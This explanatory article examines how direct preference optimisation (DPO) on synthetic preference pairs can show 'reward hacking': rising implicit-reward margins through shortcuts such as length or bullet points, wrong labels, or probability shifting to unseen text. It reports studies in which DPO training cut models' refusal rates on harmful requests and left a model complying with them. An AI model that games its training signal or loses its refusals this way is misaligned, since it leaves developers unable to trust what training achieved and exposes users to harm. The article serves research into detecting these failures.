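# Reward Hacking in Direct Preference Optimisation on Synthetic Preference Data, and How to Detect It

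## What does DPO optimise, and what counts as hacking it?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts a language model after its main training so that it favours some kinds of answer over others. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers collect pairs of answers with a human judgement of which is better, train a second network (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning and trains the language model directly on the pairs, which is much like training a classifier.

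Today the preference pairs often come from other AI models. This synthetic data is cheap, but it contains patterns that predict which answer is labelled better without reflecting quality. For example, the preferred answers may be longer or use more bullet points, and a model can fit the labels by learning those patterns. Many researchers call the result reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning for scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to reward. They disagree about whether the term makes sense for a method that has no reward model, and it is hard to follow their disagreement without knowing what DPO optimises.

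### From one pair to a loss

A preference pair might contain the prompt "Why does ice float?" and two responses. One says that water expands as it freezes and so becomes less dense, and the other says it floats because of air bubbles trapped in the ice. A person or a model labels the first "chosen" and the second "rejected". These labels record which response is better, but not how much better or why.

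The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, turns such a verdict into a claim about hidden scores. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is 2 higher than the other's has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and this property makes DPO possible.

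RLHF fits r to many labelled pairs and then looks for the policy π (the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses) that maximises

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the initial policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was fitted to, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

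This problem has an exact solution, known before DPO:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling term Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute, so the formula was of little direct use. DPO reads it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

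r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both carry the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. Only probabilities that the two language models can compute are left. The policy in training takes the place of the optimum, and DPO minimises the negative log-likelihood of the labels. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

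−log σ( β log[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] )

and training averages it over the dataset.

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of a response. The reward margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Training software usually plots all of these. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a common variant that divides each log-ratio by the response's length in tokens (word fragments) to reduce bias toward long answers. Its margins are therefore on a different scale from those of plain DPO.

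At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so for the ice pair both log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. If training with β = 0.1 then raises the log-ratio of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 15, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −1.5, the margin is 2.0 and the loss is 0.127. The policy now implies an 88% chance that the density answer is the better one.

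A large margin can come from small changes in the probability of each token. In this example, the chosen response has become about 150 times as likely as before, and the rejected one about three million times less likely. But if each response is 300 tokens long, the average log-probability per token has risen by less than 0.02 for the chosen response and fallen by less than 0.05 for the rejected one.

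The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(−margin). For the ice pair, that weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.12 once the margin is 2.0, so the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly contribute most to each update. With a β of 0.1, a margin of 2.0 needs a gap of 20 between the two log-ratios, whereas with a β of 0.5 a gap of 4 is enough. So a low β lets the policy move much further from the reference model for the same loss.

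Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt. The labels can therefore determine the margin between two implicit rewards but not the level of either one. A policy that lowered the log-probability of the preferred answer to the ice question by 10, and that of the rejected answer by 30, would have the same loss of 0.127. The accuracy in a training log is even less informative, because it counts a margin of 0.01 the same as a margin of 10.

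In RLHF, an explicit KL penalty acts on the policy's own responses throughout training. DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during optimisation, as the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* points out (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026). The policy generates no responses during DPO training, so there are none to penalise.

### Where the pairs come from

In the original outline of DPO, the reference model writes both responses and people label them. Rafailov and colleagues expected that practitioners would often reuse public datasets written by another model. They suggested first training the reference model on the chosen responses in such cases, to narrow the mismatch between the model and the data. Synthetic data tend to widen this mismatch again, because the generators (the models that write the responses) can be any models. Practitioners use four recipes for making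 synthetic preference data.

One kind of synthetic preference data is the judged pool, in which several generators answer each prompt and a judge, either a language model or a reward model, picks the winning answer. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of this kind, takes answers from four of 17 models for each prompt (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *More is Less*).

Strong-against-weak pairing needs no judge because a stronger model writes every chosen response and a weaker one writes every rejected response. In Intel's orca_dpo_pairs dataset, GPT-4 wrote the chosen responses and a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model wrote the rejected ones. The usual justification is the delta learning hypothesis, which Scott Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. Under this hypothesis, the policy learns from the gap in quality within a pair, so the stronger generator need not be better than the model being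 trained. Some developers use the policy's own answers as the rejected responses.

In self-ranking, the policy's starting copy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest and lowest scorers become the pair. This is the closest of the four to the original outline. It also brings back a reward model, but to label responses rather than to give the policy a score to maximise.

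The last recipe uses opposed system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the conversation. One model answers the same question twice, once told to show the wanted trait and once told to show its opposite. The developer then removes both instructions and trains on the question with the two answers.

The labels in these recipes mean different things. A judge's label records which of two texts the judge preferred. In strong-against-weak pairing and with opposed prompts, the label records which model or prompt produced each text, so nobody has to read them. Every recipe also leaves patterns in the wording, and judges add their own preferences.

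### DPO in current training pipelines

Open model reports give the best public view of where DPO fits in training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a model family from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are all public. After pretraining, the models go through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), then DPO, then reinforcement learning, largely on tasks where a program can check the result. For the reasoning models, the team built its DPO data from strong-against-weak pairs on 200,000 prompts, with Qwen 3 32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen 3 0.6B the rejected ones. Further imitation of the 32B model's reasoning had made Olmo worse, but the same texts helped when paired with worse responses. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a benchmark average rose from 70.1 after fine-tuning to 72.7 after DPO. Reinforcement learning straight after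 fine-tuning reached 71.9, and all three stages together reached 74.1. These are single runs, so a one-point gap is weak evidence. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the chat models' DPO data include 125,000 strong-against-weak pairs and 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model. Ettinger and colleagues remark that most recent reasoning models had skipped preference tuning. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, note that most frontier developers do not disclose their preference pairs, so outsiders cannot say how much those developers rely on DPO. As of October 2026, Curci and colleagues still saw good reasons to use DPO. It needs less compute than methods that require fresh samples from the policy, it works where no program can check an answer, and it gives later reinforcement learning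 a better starting point than fine-tuning alone.

### Hacking without a reward model

Reward hacking has a fairly clear meaning in RLHF. The reward model scores text the policy has just written, training shifts the policy towards text that scores well, and over many rounds the policy comes to produce text that the reward model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives the two usual explanations. The text may be unlike the reward model's training data, or the reward model may have learned spurious correlations from that data.

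DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and during training the policy only computes probabilities for responses in a fixed dataset, so there is no search for exploits. The same 2024 paper acknowledges that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for DPO and related methods, although the symptoms look like those seen with a separate reward model.

Averaged over the policy's own responses, DPO's implicit reward equals β times the KL divergence from the reference model. It is therefore never negative, and it grows whenever the policy moves away from the reference model, for better or worse. If the implicit reward replaced the reward model's score in the definition of hacking, every DPO-trained model that has changed at all would have "learned to write text with high implicit reward". That description is informative only when the implicit reward is measured on labelled pairs and compared with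 an outside test of behaviour. Curci and colleagues define reward hacking this way, as a rise in margin and accuracy during training without a matching improvement on benchmarks.

That definition describes a symptom that at least three different faults can produce. Researchers tend to use the same name for all of these faults.

The most discussed fault is learning a shortcut. Suppose the density answer is correct but also a bulleted list, while the bubble answer is a plain paragraph. Of the margin of 2.0, 0.3 might come from the physics and 1.7 from the bullets. The loss is 0.127 however the margin is split. If the model is then given a correct paragraph and a wrong list, the margin in favour of the correct answer is 0.3 − 1.7 = −1.4, so the model favours the wrong one even though the label it learned from was right.

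*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) divides the features of a response into core features, which determine the preference, and spurious features, which do not but may still correlate with it. For a log-linear policy, whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features, the margin splits exactly into a core part and a spurious part, and DPO can lower its loss by increasing either. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) summarises the two ways spurious features gain weight. If chosen responses have more bullets on average, the policy starts to favour bullets from the first gradient step. Even with no average difference, bullets can gain weight through leakage, when pairs that differ more in substance also tend to differ in bullets. Both effects depend on the distribution of the pairs, so adding more pairs from the same source would not remove the policy's reliance on spurious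 features.

Wrong labels are a separate problem. If the judge preferred the bubble answer because it sounded more assured, a policy that learns to blame air bubbles has learned the labelled preference rather than a shortcut. Djuhera and colleagues give a rough idea of how often labels might be wrong. They scored the pairs in five open DPO datasets with an independent reward model, and in four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer) it agreed with the label in only 70–80% of pairs. The remaining 20–30% is not the label error rate, because the reward model also makes mistakes and some pairs are so similar that the label is close to arbitrary. Still, a second reward model gave similar results, and the study reports that pairs in the wrong order degrade performance.

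Random labelling errors mostly dilute the training signal, but systematic errors teach the model a pattern, which makes wrong labels harder to separate from shortcuts. For example, a judge that favours long answers will mislabel some pairs and also make length a predictor of the label in the rest. The practical way to distinguish the two problems is to read the pairs. A careful reader would overturn a wrong label, and relabelling fixes it. With a pure shortcut, the reader would agree with every label, but the labels would still correlate with a feature such as length, so relabelling wouldn't help.

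The remaining fault occurs when probability moves to responses outside the data. Here the policy stops blaming air bubbles but explains density no more often than before. It might refuse or ramble instead. The loss does not directly constrain text that appears in no pair, so the probability taken from the bubble answer can go almost anywhere. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, warn that training on a fixed dataset can produce bad policies that choose responses outside it and still have a low loss. They add that minimising the DPO loss on finite data does not keep the policy's log-ratios close to the reference model's. IPO, a related method, does this better by aiming for a fixed margin. The fault can occur even when every label is correct and no feature gives the label away. In RLHF the reward model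 would score such responses, however badly, whereas in DPO nothing evaluates them until someone samples from the finished model.

Moya and colleagues describe this behaviour in statistical terms, and on that reading the word "hacking" adds little. DPO is a logistic regression on differences between responses. Like any regression, it uses whatever predicts the label, and it fails when that correlation no longer holds in deployment. "Hacking" suggests a strategy, and minimising a fixed loss on a fixed dataset involves none. The statistical account also identifies which features the policy will pick up, explains why more of the same data will not help, and suggests a remedy, which is to add pairs in which the two responses are equally good and differ only in the spurious feature.

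The argument for keeping the word "hacking" is that an error in DPO's implicit reward changes what the model does. Wang and colleagues argue that a designer optimises a proxy for the true reward they have in mind, and that this proxy can be explicit, as in RLHF, or implicit, as in DPO. In DPO the policy and the implicit reward are the same object, so a policy that overrates bullet points also writes them, whereas a classifier with the same error would only misfile some documents. In one of their experiments, GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the policy's own answers served as the rejected ones. Training loss dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps, but the resulting model still complied with harmful requests at a high rate.

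DPO also resembles RLHF in a way that ordinary overfitting does not obviously explain. In the scaling-law study, Rafailov and colleagues found that the quality of summaries rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, as it does in RLHF. Their models had 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and are small and old by now. Policies with a loose constraint were often at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data, before they had seen any pair twice. Rafailov and colleagues also cite earlier work in which DPO models wrote longer and longer responses while their win rate stopped improving. They conclude that more seems to be going on than simple supervised learning.

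The two camps disagree more about where to look for faults than about the facts. Those who take the statistical view look at the features of the data. This works very well for shortcuts, but less well when probability shifts to text that no pair contains, since there may be no spurious feature to find. Those who describe the problem as hacking look at the gap between implicit reward and behaviour, which reveals all three faults but doesn't distinguish between them. The term "hacking" fits wrong labels worst, because in that case the policy learned the preferences it was trained on.

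On balance, "reward hacking" works best as the name of the symptom, with the shortcut as one possible cause. The definition also depends on how improvement is measured. Curci and colleagues use benchmarks of mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction following. By that test, training that taught a model only a warmer tone would count as reward hacking, even if that tone was all the developers wanted. It is safer to compare what the model learned with what the preference pairs were supposed to teach.

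## How can the implicit reward rise while behaviour does not improve?

DPO computes the implicit reward only on the texts in the dataset. Behaviour is what the policy writes when prompted, and most of that text appears in no preference pair. The implicit reward can rise without behaviour improving in several ways, some of which can occur even when the labels are correct.

### Only the difference counts

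As the ice example showed, very different log-ratios can give the same loss. With β = 0.1, log-ratios of −20 for the density answer and −40 for the bubble answer give the same margin, accuracy and loss as +5 and −15. But in the first case, the correct answer has become about 485 million times less likely.

Another weakness of reward accuracy is that it compares the policy with the reference model. As Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, a pair counts as "correct" when the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one are better than they were under the reference model, even if they are still poor. If the reference model wrote the bubble answer 1,000 times as often as the density answer, and the trained policy writes it 10 times as often, the margin is 0.46 and the pair counts as correct, although someone who asks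 about ice will still nearly always get the bubble answer. Wills and colleagues conclude that reward accuracy alone cannot establish that responses have improved.

A model's implicit reward can rank responses almost perfectly even when the model cannot generate a correct one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed this with Hamiltonian cycles in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on preference pairs in which only the chosen response was a Hamiltonian cycle. On new graphs, its implicit reward was higher for the real cycle in 99.3% of pairs, but the model failed to produce a cycle for any graph, including those it had trained on.

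Their theorem shows why this can happen. A policy can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ without raising the probability of answering correctly by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). For a margin of 2 and a β of 0.1, that factor is the same 485 million. After an increase of that size, a model that used to answer correctly once in 10¹⁵ attempts would still succeed only about once in two million.

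### Where the lost probability goes

Several groups had seen both responses in a pair lose probability during training, even though the gradient of the loss pushes the chosen response up. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement and defined it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also falls. Since probabilities sum to one, some other text must become more likely. They call the displacement benign if that text is as good as the chosen response, and catastrophic if it is much worse.

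Earlier work attributed the fall in the chosen response's probability to limited model capacity, long responses or the interaction of many training examples. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training on a single prompt in each run, with one-token responses. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When "No" was chosen and "Never" rejected, the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B, a small open model, fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and versions of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. In Llama-3-8B, with "Sure" chosen over "Yes", the tokens that gained most included "No" and "Never". These results are averages over ten runs, each with a different prompt. The models are now old, but that matters little because the setting is so simple.

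A language model scores each possible next token by comparing a hidden vector, which summarises the text so far, with a stored vector for that token. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out.

In a made-up example, each token's vector has two numbers, the first for how negative the word is and the second for how ordinary it is as a short reply. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), which is also the vector for "Yes". Adding this difference to the hidden vector, with the token vectors held fixed, adds 2 to the score of "Yes", leaves "No" unchanged and subtracts 2 from "Never". If the starting probabilities were 80% for "No" and 10% for each of the others, they become about 52% for "No", 48% for "Yes" and 1% for "Never".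 The margin of "No" over "Never" has risen, as the loss required, but the model is now nearly as likely to agree as to disagree.

For longer responses, displacement also depends on the hidden vectors at every position, and the theory predicts more of it when the chosen and rejected responses have similar vectors. To test this, Razin and colleagues scored pairs from UltraFeedback with a measure they call centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES), then trained models on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores. Chosen responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring subsets. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the effect. The effect therefore depends on similarity between the model's hidden vectors, which a person comparing the two texts could easily miss.

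Their most worrying result concerns refusals. They wanted two chat models to refuse harmful requests more often, and used a method close to self-ranking. The model wrote two responses to each request, a judge model marked each as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred over non-refusals. A reward model decided ties. Because both chat models already refused most of the time, more than 70% of the prompts produced two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Deciding ties at random gave much the same result, so the reward model's ranking of refusals did not cause the drop.

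Training only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal also lowered the refusal rate. The drop therefore can't be due only to the pairs with two refusals, where the difference between the chosen and rejected responses contains almost nothing about refusing. In both groups, the two responses in each pair are of the same type. When the training data instead had human labels and responses from a varied set of models, the chosen responses gained probability and the refusal rate did not collapse.

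### Many policies fit the same pairs

Apart from the displacement that training causes, the loss more generally leaves most of the policy unconstrained. In their 2024 scaling-law study, Rafailov and colleagues treat the policy as a list of log-ratios, one for every possible response to every prompt. Each preference pair constrains only the difference between two entries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, so even millions of pairs leave nearly all the entries free.

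The paper's smallest example has one prompt and three responses. Suppose these are the density answer, the bubble answer and a refusal, and that the data contain the first two as a pair twice, with opposite labels, as can happen when two judges disagree. The loss is then lowest when the margin is zero. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, any policy that also does so reaches the minimum, however often it refuses. One such policy gives each answer a probability of 50% and never refuses. Another, strictly speaking a limit, always refuses.

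The example shows that a low loss cannot rule out a bad policy, but it does not show that training will find one. A policy that starts as a copy of the reference model already has a margin of zero, so the full gradient is zero and training does not push it towards refusing. A real network also shares parameters across responses, so training on one response changes the probabilities of many others, often sensibly.

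Rafailov and colleagues looked for evidence of that in a toy version of text generation, where the policy makes three successive choices with three options each. They first trained a small recurrent network to imitate three of the 27 possible paths, then applied DPO with a single preference between two of those three. The network often moved a substantial share of its probability onto a few paths that were neither chosen nor rejected. This happened with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, and also under two related losses. The DPO runs were noisy, and at least one kept much of its probability on the chosen path. They report the results as plots, without summarising how often each outcome occurred, so the experiment is better evidence that this shift can happen than of how often it does.

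They also suggest why probability might move to unseen text in particular. The scores a DPO-trained model gives to possible next tokens can be read as estimates of how well the response will turn out. The estimate for a half-finished response depends on the estimates for every possible next token, including tokens that never follow it in the training pairs. Errors in the estimates for those tokens can therefore affect the other estimates. With a small β, the highest estimate dominates, so one badly overrated token can have a large effect. This is a known problem in reinforcement learning from fixed data, though the study does not directly test whether it causes the failures in language models.

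More varied data would help, but the theoretical requirement is severe. Raheja and Pochhi summarise a result by Song and colleagues showing that methods trained on fixed pairs, including DPO, can be sure of reaching the best policy only if their data covers the responses of every policy they might end up with. For the same guarantee, reinforcement learning on the policy's own responses needs coverage only of what the best policy would write.

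### Certain labels remove the restraint

Contradictory labels limit how large the implicit reward margin can grow. When labels never conflict, the loss has no minimum at any finite margin, and β no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model.

According to Wills and colleagues, if judges would prefer the chosen response with probability p, the best margin for that pair is exactly log(p / (1 − p)). This is 1.1 when p is 75%, 4.6 when p is 99%, and infinite when p is 100%. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that, in DPO's optimal policy, the gap between the two log-ratios equals the reward difference divided by β. An infinite reward difference therefore gives an infinite gap whether β is 0.1 or 0.5. As *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains, the rejected response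 ends up with zero probability relative to the chosen one, however strong the KL term is meant to be.

Synthetic preference data often show one response preferred with certainty. In strong-against-weak pairing, the stronger generator's response is always labelled as preferred, by construction. Even a judge whose verdicts would vary across repeated runs usually labels each pair only once, which makes the observed preference 100%. A flexible enough policy can fit all of these labels.

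RLHF starts from the same labels but fits a separate reward model. According to the summary by Calandriello and colleagues, this step acts as regularisation, and DPO removes it. An imperfectly trained reward model gives finite scores, so a KL penalty can still constrain the policy.

How much this matters in a run of ordinary length is less clear. A pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.12 at a margin of 2 to 0.007 at a margin of 5, and training normally stops after one or two passes over the data, long before margins approach infinity. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the choice of β clearly affected how far the policy had moved by the end of training. β therefore affects how fast the policy moves, even though the loss itself sets no point at which it should stop.

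The loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, even after the policy has the order right. With β = 0.1, moving from a margin of 2 to a margin of 5 cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.007 and widens the gap between the two log-ratios from 20 to 50. The policy still ranks the pair the same way and has learned nothing new about ice, but it has moved much further from the reference model. If bullet points distinguish the chosen responses from the rejected ones, the policy can widen the gap by favouring bullet points more strongly.

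IPO, proposed by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, aims for a fixed margin, which removes the incentive to keep widening it. However, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO, like DPO, constrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, leaving each free to drift. Razin and colleagues found similar displacement effects with IPO in their 2024 experiments, which supports this objection.

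### The implicit reward depends on wording

Chosen and rejected responses usually differ in many ways, and the policy doesn't learn all the differences equally fast. Rafailov and colleagues cite work by Im and Li showing that DPO and similar methods prioritise features that are simple and common in the data. Length is an obvious example. Rafailov and colleagues tested how well a response's length predicted its log-ratio on held-out prompts in their own models. Length was most predictive in the smallest model, and at every model size it was more predictive when the KL constraint was tight. They suggest that a policy with little capacity, or little room to move, relies more on simple features. If so, raising β may not be a good defence against shortcuts, because it limits how far the policy moves but may direct more of that movement into length.

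Comparing the implicit reward with an explicit reward model shows more clearly what the implicit reward learns. An explicit reward model is a language model with one extra layer that turns the hidden vector for a whole response into a score. It can start from the same network as a DPO policy and train on the same pairs with the same loss. The two then differ only in how they compute the reward, so this difference must cause any gap in accuracy on new pairs.

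In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit and explicit rewards using three chat models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on one of three preference datasets, then tested on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others. The two kinds of reward performed about equally on the same dataset, where the explicit reward was ahead in 52% of experiments, but the explicit reward was ahead in more than 90% on the other datasets. There, the implicit reward was modestly less accurate, by 3% on average and 7% at most. The gap also appeared when they changed only the prompts, or only the model that had written the responses.

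Razin and colleagues (2025) explain much of this by analysing single training steps. When an explicit reward model trains on a pair, its score for another response rises if that response's hidden vector is closer to the chosen response's vector than to the rejected one's. Hidden vectors encode much of a response's meaning, so the score for a paraphrase of the chosen response also tends to rise. With the implicit reward, the effect also depends on whether the paraphrase uses the same tokens as the chosen response, because different tokens compete for probability at the same position. Training that makes "Yes" more likely as the opening word can make "Absolutely" less likely, although both express agreement.

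One experiment used eight handwritten responses, four agreeing with a statement (chosen) and four disagreeing (rejected). After training, both the explicit and implicit rewards ranked the original responses perfectly. The explicit reward also ranked paraphrases perfectly, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Training the policy to prefer agreement had made it almost always prefer disagreement when the responses were paraphrased.

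Eight short responses are an extreme case, and the effect is weaker on ordinary datasets. Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, training on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out, same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
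| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out, same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The RewardMATH rows matter most for monitoring a training run. The implicit reward's accuracy is nearly perfect on held-out pairs from the same source but close to chance on mathematics from another source, where the explicit reward's accuracy does not fall. Held-out accuracy is a standard check for overfitting, but it did not reveal this problem because the held-out pairs shared the wording of the training pairs.

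The evidence is mixed. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward was ten points better than the explicit reward on mathematics and code, and the study doesn't explain why. The two studies also disagree about familiar chat data, where Lin and colleagues found no gap and the later work found one of more than ten points. They used different models and training settings, and neither study explains the disagreement. Both support the fairly narrow claim that the implicit reward is more fragile when the wording changes.

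All these figures measure ranking, and a policy could rank responses badly but write well. Lin and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour by training a 2-billion-parameter model for two more rounds, using either an explicit reward model or the implicit reward to label its new responses. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers with GPT-4's, the model's win rate was 10.1% after the initial DPO. It rose to 13.9% with the explicit reward model's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit reward's labels. The implicit reward was therefore still of some use as a judge, though noticeably less than the explicit reward model.

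### When a falling likelihood is harmless

The chosen responses can lose probability during DPO even when training is working properly. Rafailov and colleagues repeat an explanation from earlier work. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO starts, so those responses resemble samples from the reference model. Averaged over such samples, the log-ratio equals minus the KL divergence of the reference model from the policy, so any departure from the reference model makes the average negative.

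The average log-ratio can fall even when training produces exactly the shift the developers wanted. Suppose the reference model gives two good answers a probability of 50% each, and training shifts this to 80% and 20%. The log-ratios are +0.47 and −0.92, which average −0.22. In the summarisation experiments, quality at first improved as the chosen responses became less likely, and declined only later. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that some fall in likelihood may even be necessary for improvement.

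The size of the fall in a chosen answer's log-probability can also be misleading, because a long answer spreads it over hundreds of tokens. The model was never likely to reproduce the exact text, and close paraphrases may have become more likely instead. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often benign in general instruction tuning, because DPO has often improved models there.

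But the reply depends on the chosen responses resembling the reference model's own output. If a stronger generator wrote them and the reference model wasn't fine-tuned on them first, the argument no longer predicts a fall in their probability, and a fall deserves more suspicion. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation either, since the one-token experiments gave similar results on models without it. Most importantly, the reply addresses how much probability the chosen responses lose, but not what gains it.

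Whether a fall in the preferred response's probability is harmful depends on which responses gain probability. In the one-token experiments, training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability went mainly to the same word with a different capital or a leading space. Training Gemma-2B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" only from 0.65 to 0.44, but this was harmful because "yes" and "Yeah" were among the responses that gained. Curves computed on the preference pairs could not have shown this difference, because the responses that gained were not in the pairs. Finding it requires sampling from the trained policy and reading the outputs. This is easy for refusals, since a response either refuses or doesn't. For open-ended answers, Razin and colleagues say it is hard to characterise which responses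 gain, and they leave the question to future work.

They advise using pairs whose responses are clearly distinct. This creates a trade-off for synthetic preference data. Two samples from one model are likely to be similar, which makes displacement more likely. Responses from two generators are easier to keep distinct, but they also differ in length, formatting and habitual phrasing, and a policy that learns simple features first may learn those instead of quality.

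## Do the models that write the responses give the label away?

In strong-against-weak pairing, the label records only which model wrote the text, so a policy can fit it by learning the two models' writing habits. Curci and colleagues derive how much a single habit reveals about the label, and argue that this leakage explains why training on fixed pairs of generators produced worse models in their experiments. Other groups have had good results with the same method, so both the argument and the experiments need scrutiny.

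### How much one habit reveals

Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as bullet points. Let p_c be the rate at which the generator of the chosen responses uses bullets, and p_r the rate for the generator of the rejected ones. Suppose someone must guess which of two responses was chosen, knowing only whether each has bullets. They pick the one with bullets, and guess at random if both or neither have them.

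If the two generators write independently, only the chosen response has bullets with probability p_c(1 − p_r), and the guess is right. Both have bullets with probability p_c·p_r, neither does with probability (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r), and in these cases the coin is right half the time. Adding up gives

accuracy = p_c(1 − p_r) + ½[p_c·p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r)] = ½ + ½(p_c − p_r)

If the model that writes the rejected responses uses bullets more often, the guesser should pick the response without them. In general, the accuracy is ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|.

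If 70% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones have bullets, only the chosen response has them in 49% of pairs, only the rejected one does in 9%, and the other 42% are ties. The guesser gets the first group and half of the ties right, for an accuracy of 70%.

Curci and colleagues assume in their proof that the two responses are independent, but the result holds without that assumption. Because ties count half, the accuracy is always ½ plus half the difference between the 49% and the 9%. That difference equals p_c − p_r even when the responses are correlated, as they usually are, since both models use more bullets when the prompt asks for a list.

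A dataset-wide average can hide the leak. Suppose half of the prompts are maths problems and half are requests for advice. On maths, the generator of the chosen responses uses bullets 80% of the time and the other generator 20%, a gap of +0.6. On advice the rates swap, and the gap is −0.6. Overall, both generators use bullets half the time, so the formula gives 50%, no better than chance, although it gives 80% within each domain. The policy takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to use more bullets for maths and fewer for advice.

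Several habits together also identify the chosen response more reliably than one does. If three unrelated features each appear in 70% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones, picking the response with more of them identifies the chosen one 84% of the time. With ten such features, this rises to 97%.

### When mixing generators weakens the effect

With many generators, the gap in the formula becomes an average over all the pairs. If half of the pairs come from generators with bullet rates of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other half from generators with rates of 0.3 and 0.7, the average gap is zero and bullets alone no longer predict the label. Curci and colleagues prove that a pool of generators removes the gap completely if the judge picks the winner on quality alone and the feature is unrelated to quality across the pool. Real pools rarely meet either condition. Judges favour things other than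 quality, and if better models tend to write longer answers, length will predict the label however many models are in the pool.

The roles of the generators matter as well as their number. Twenty models from ten families give little protection if the larger model in each family always writes the preferred response and larger models share a habit. Generators must also be mixed within each domain. A dataset that uses one pair for maths and another for advice has four generators, but each domain still has a fixed pair.

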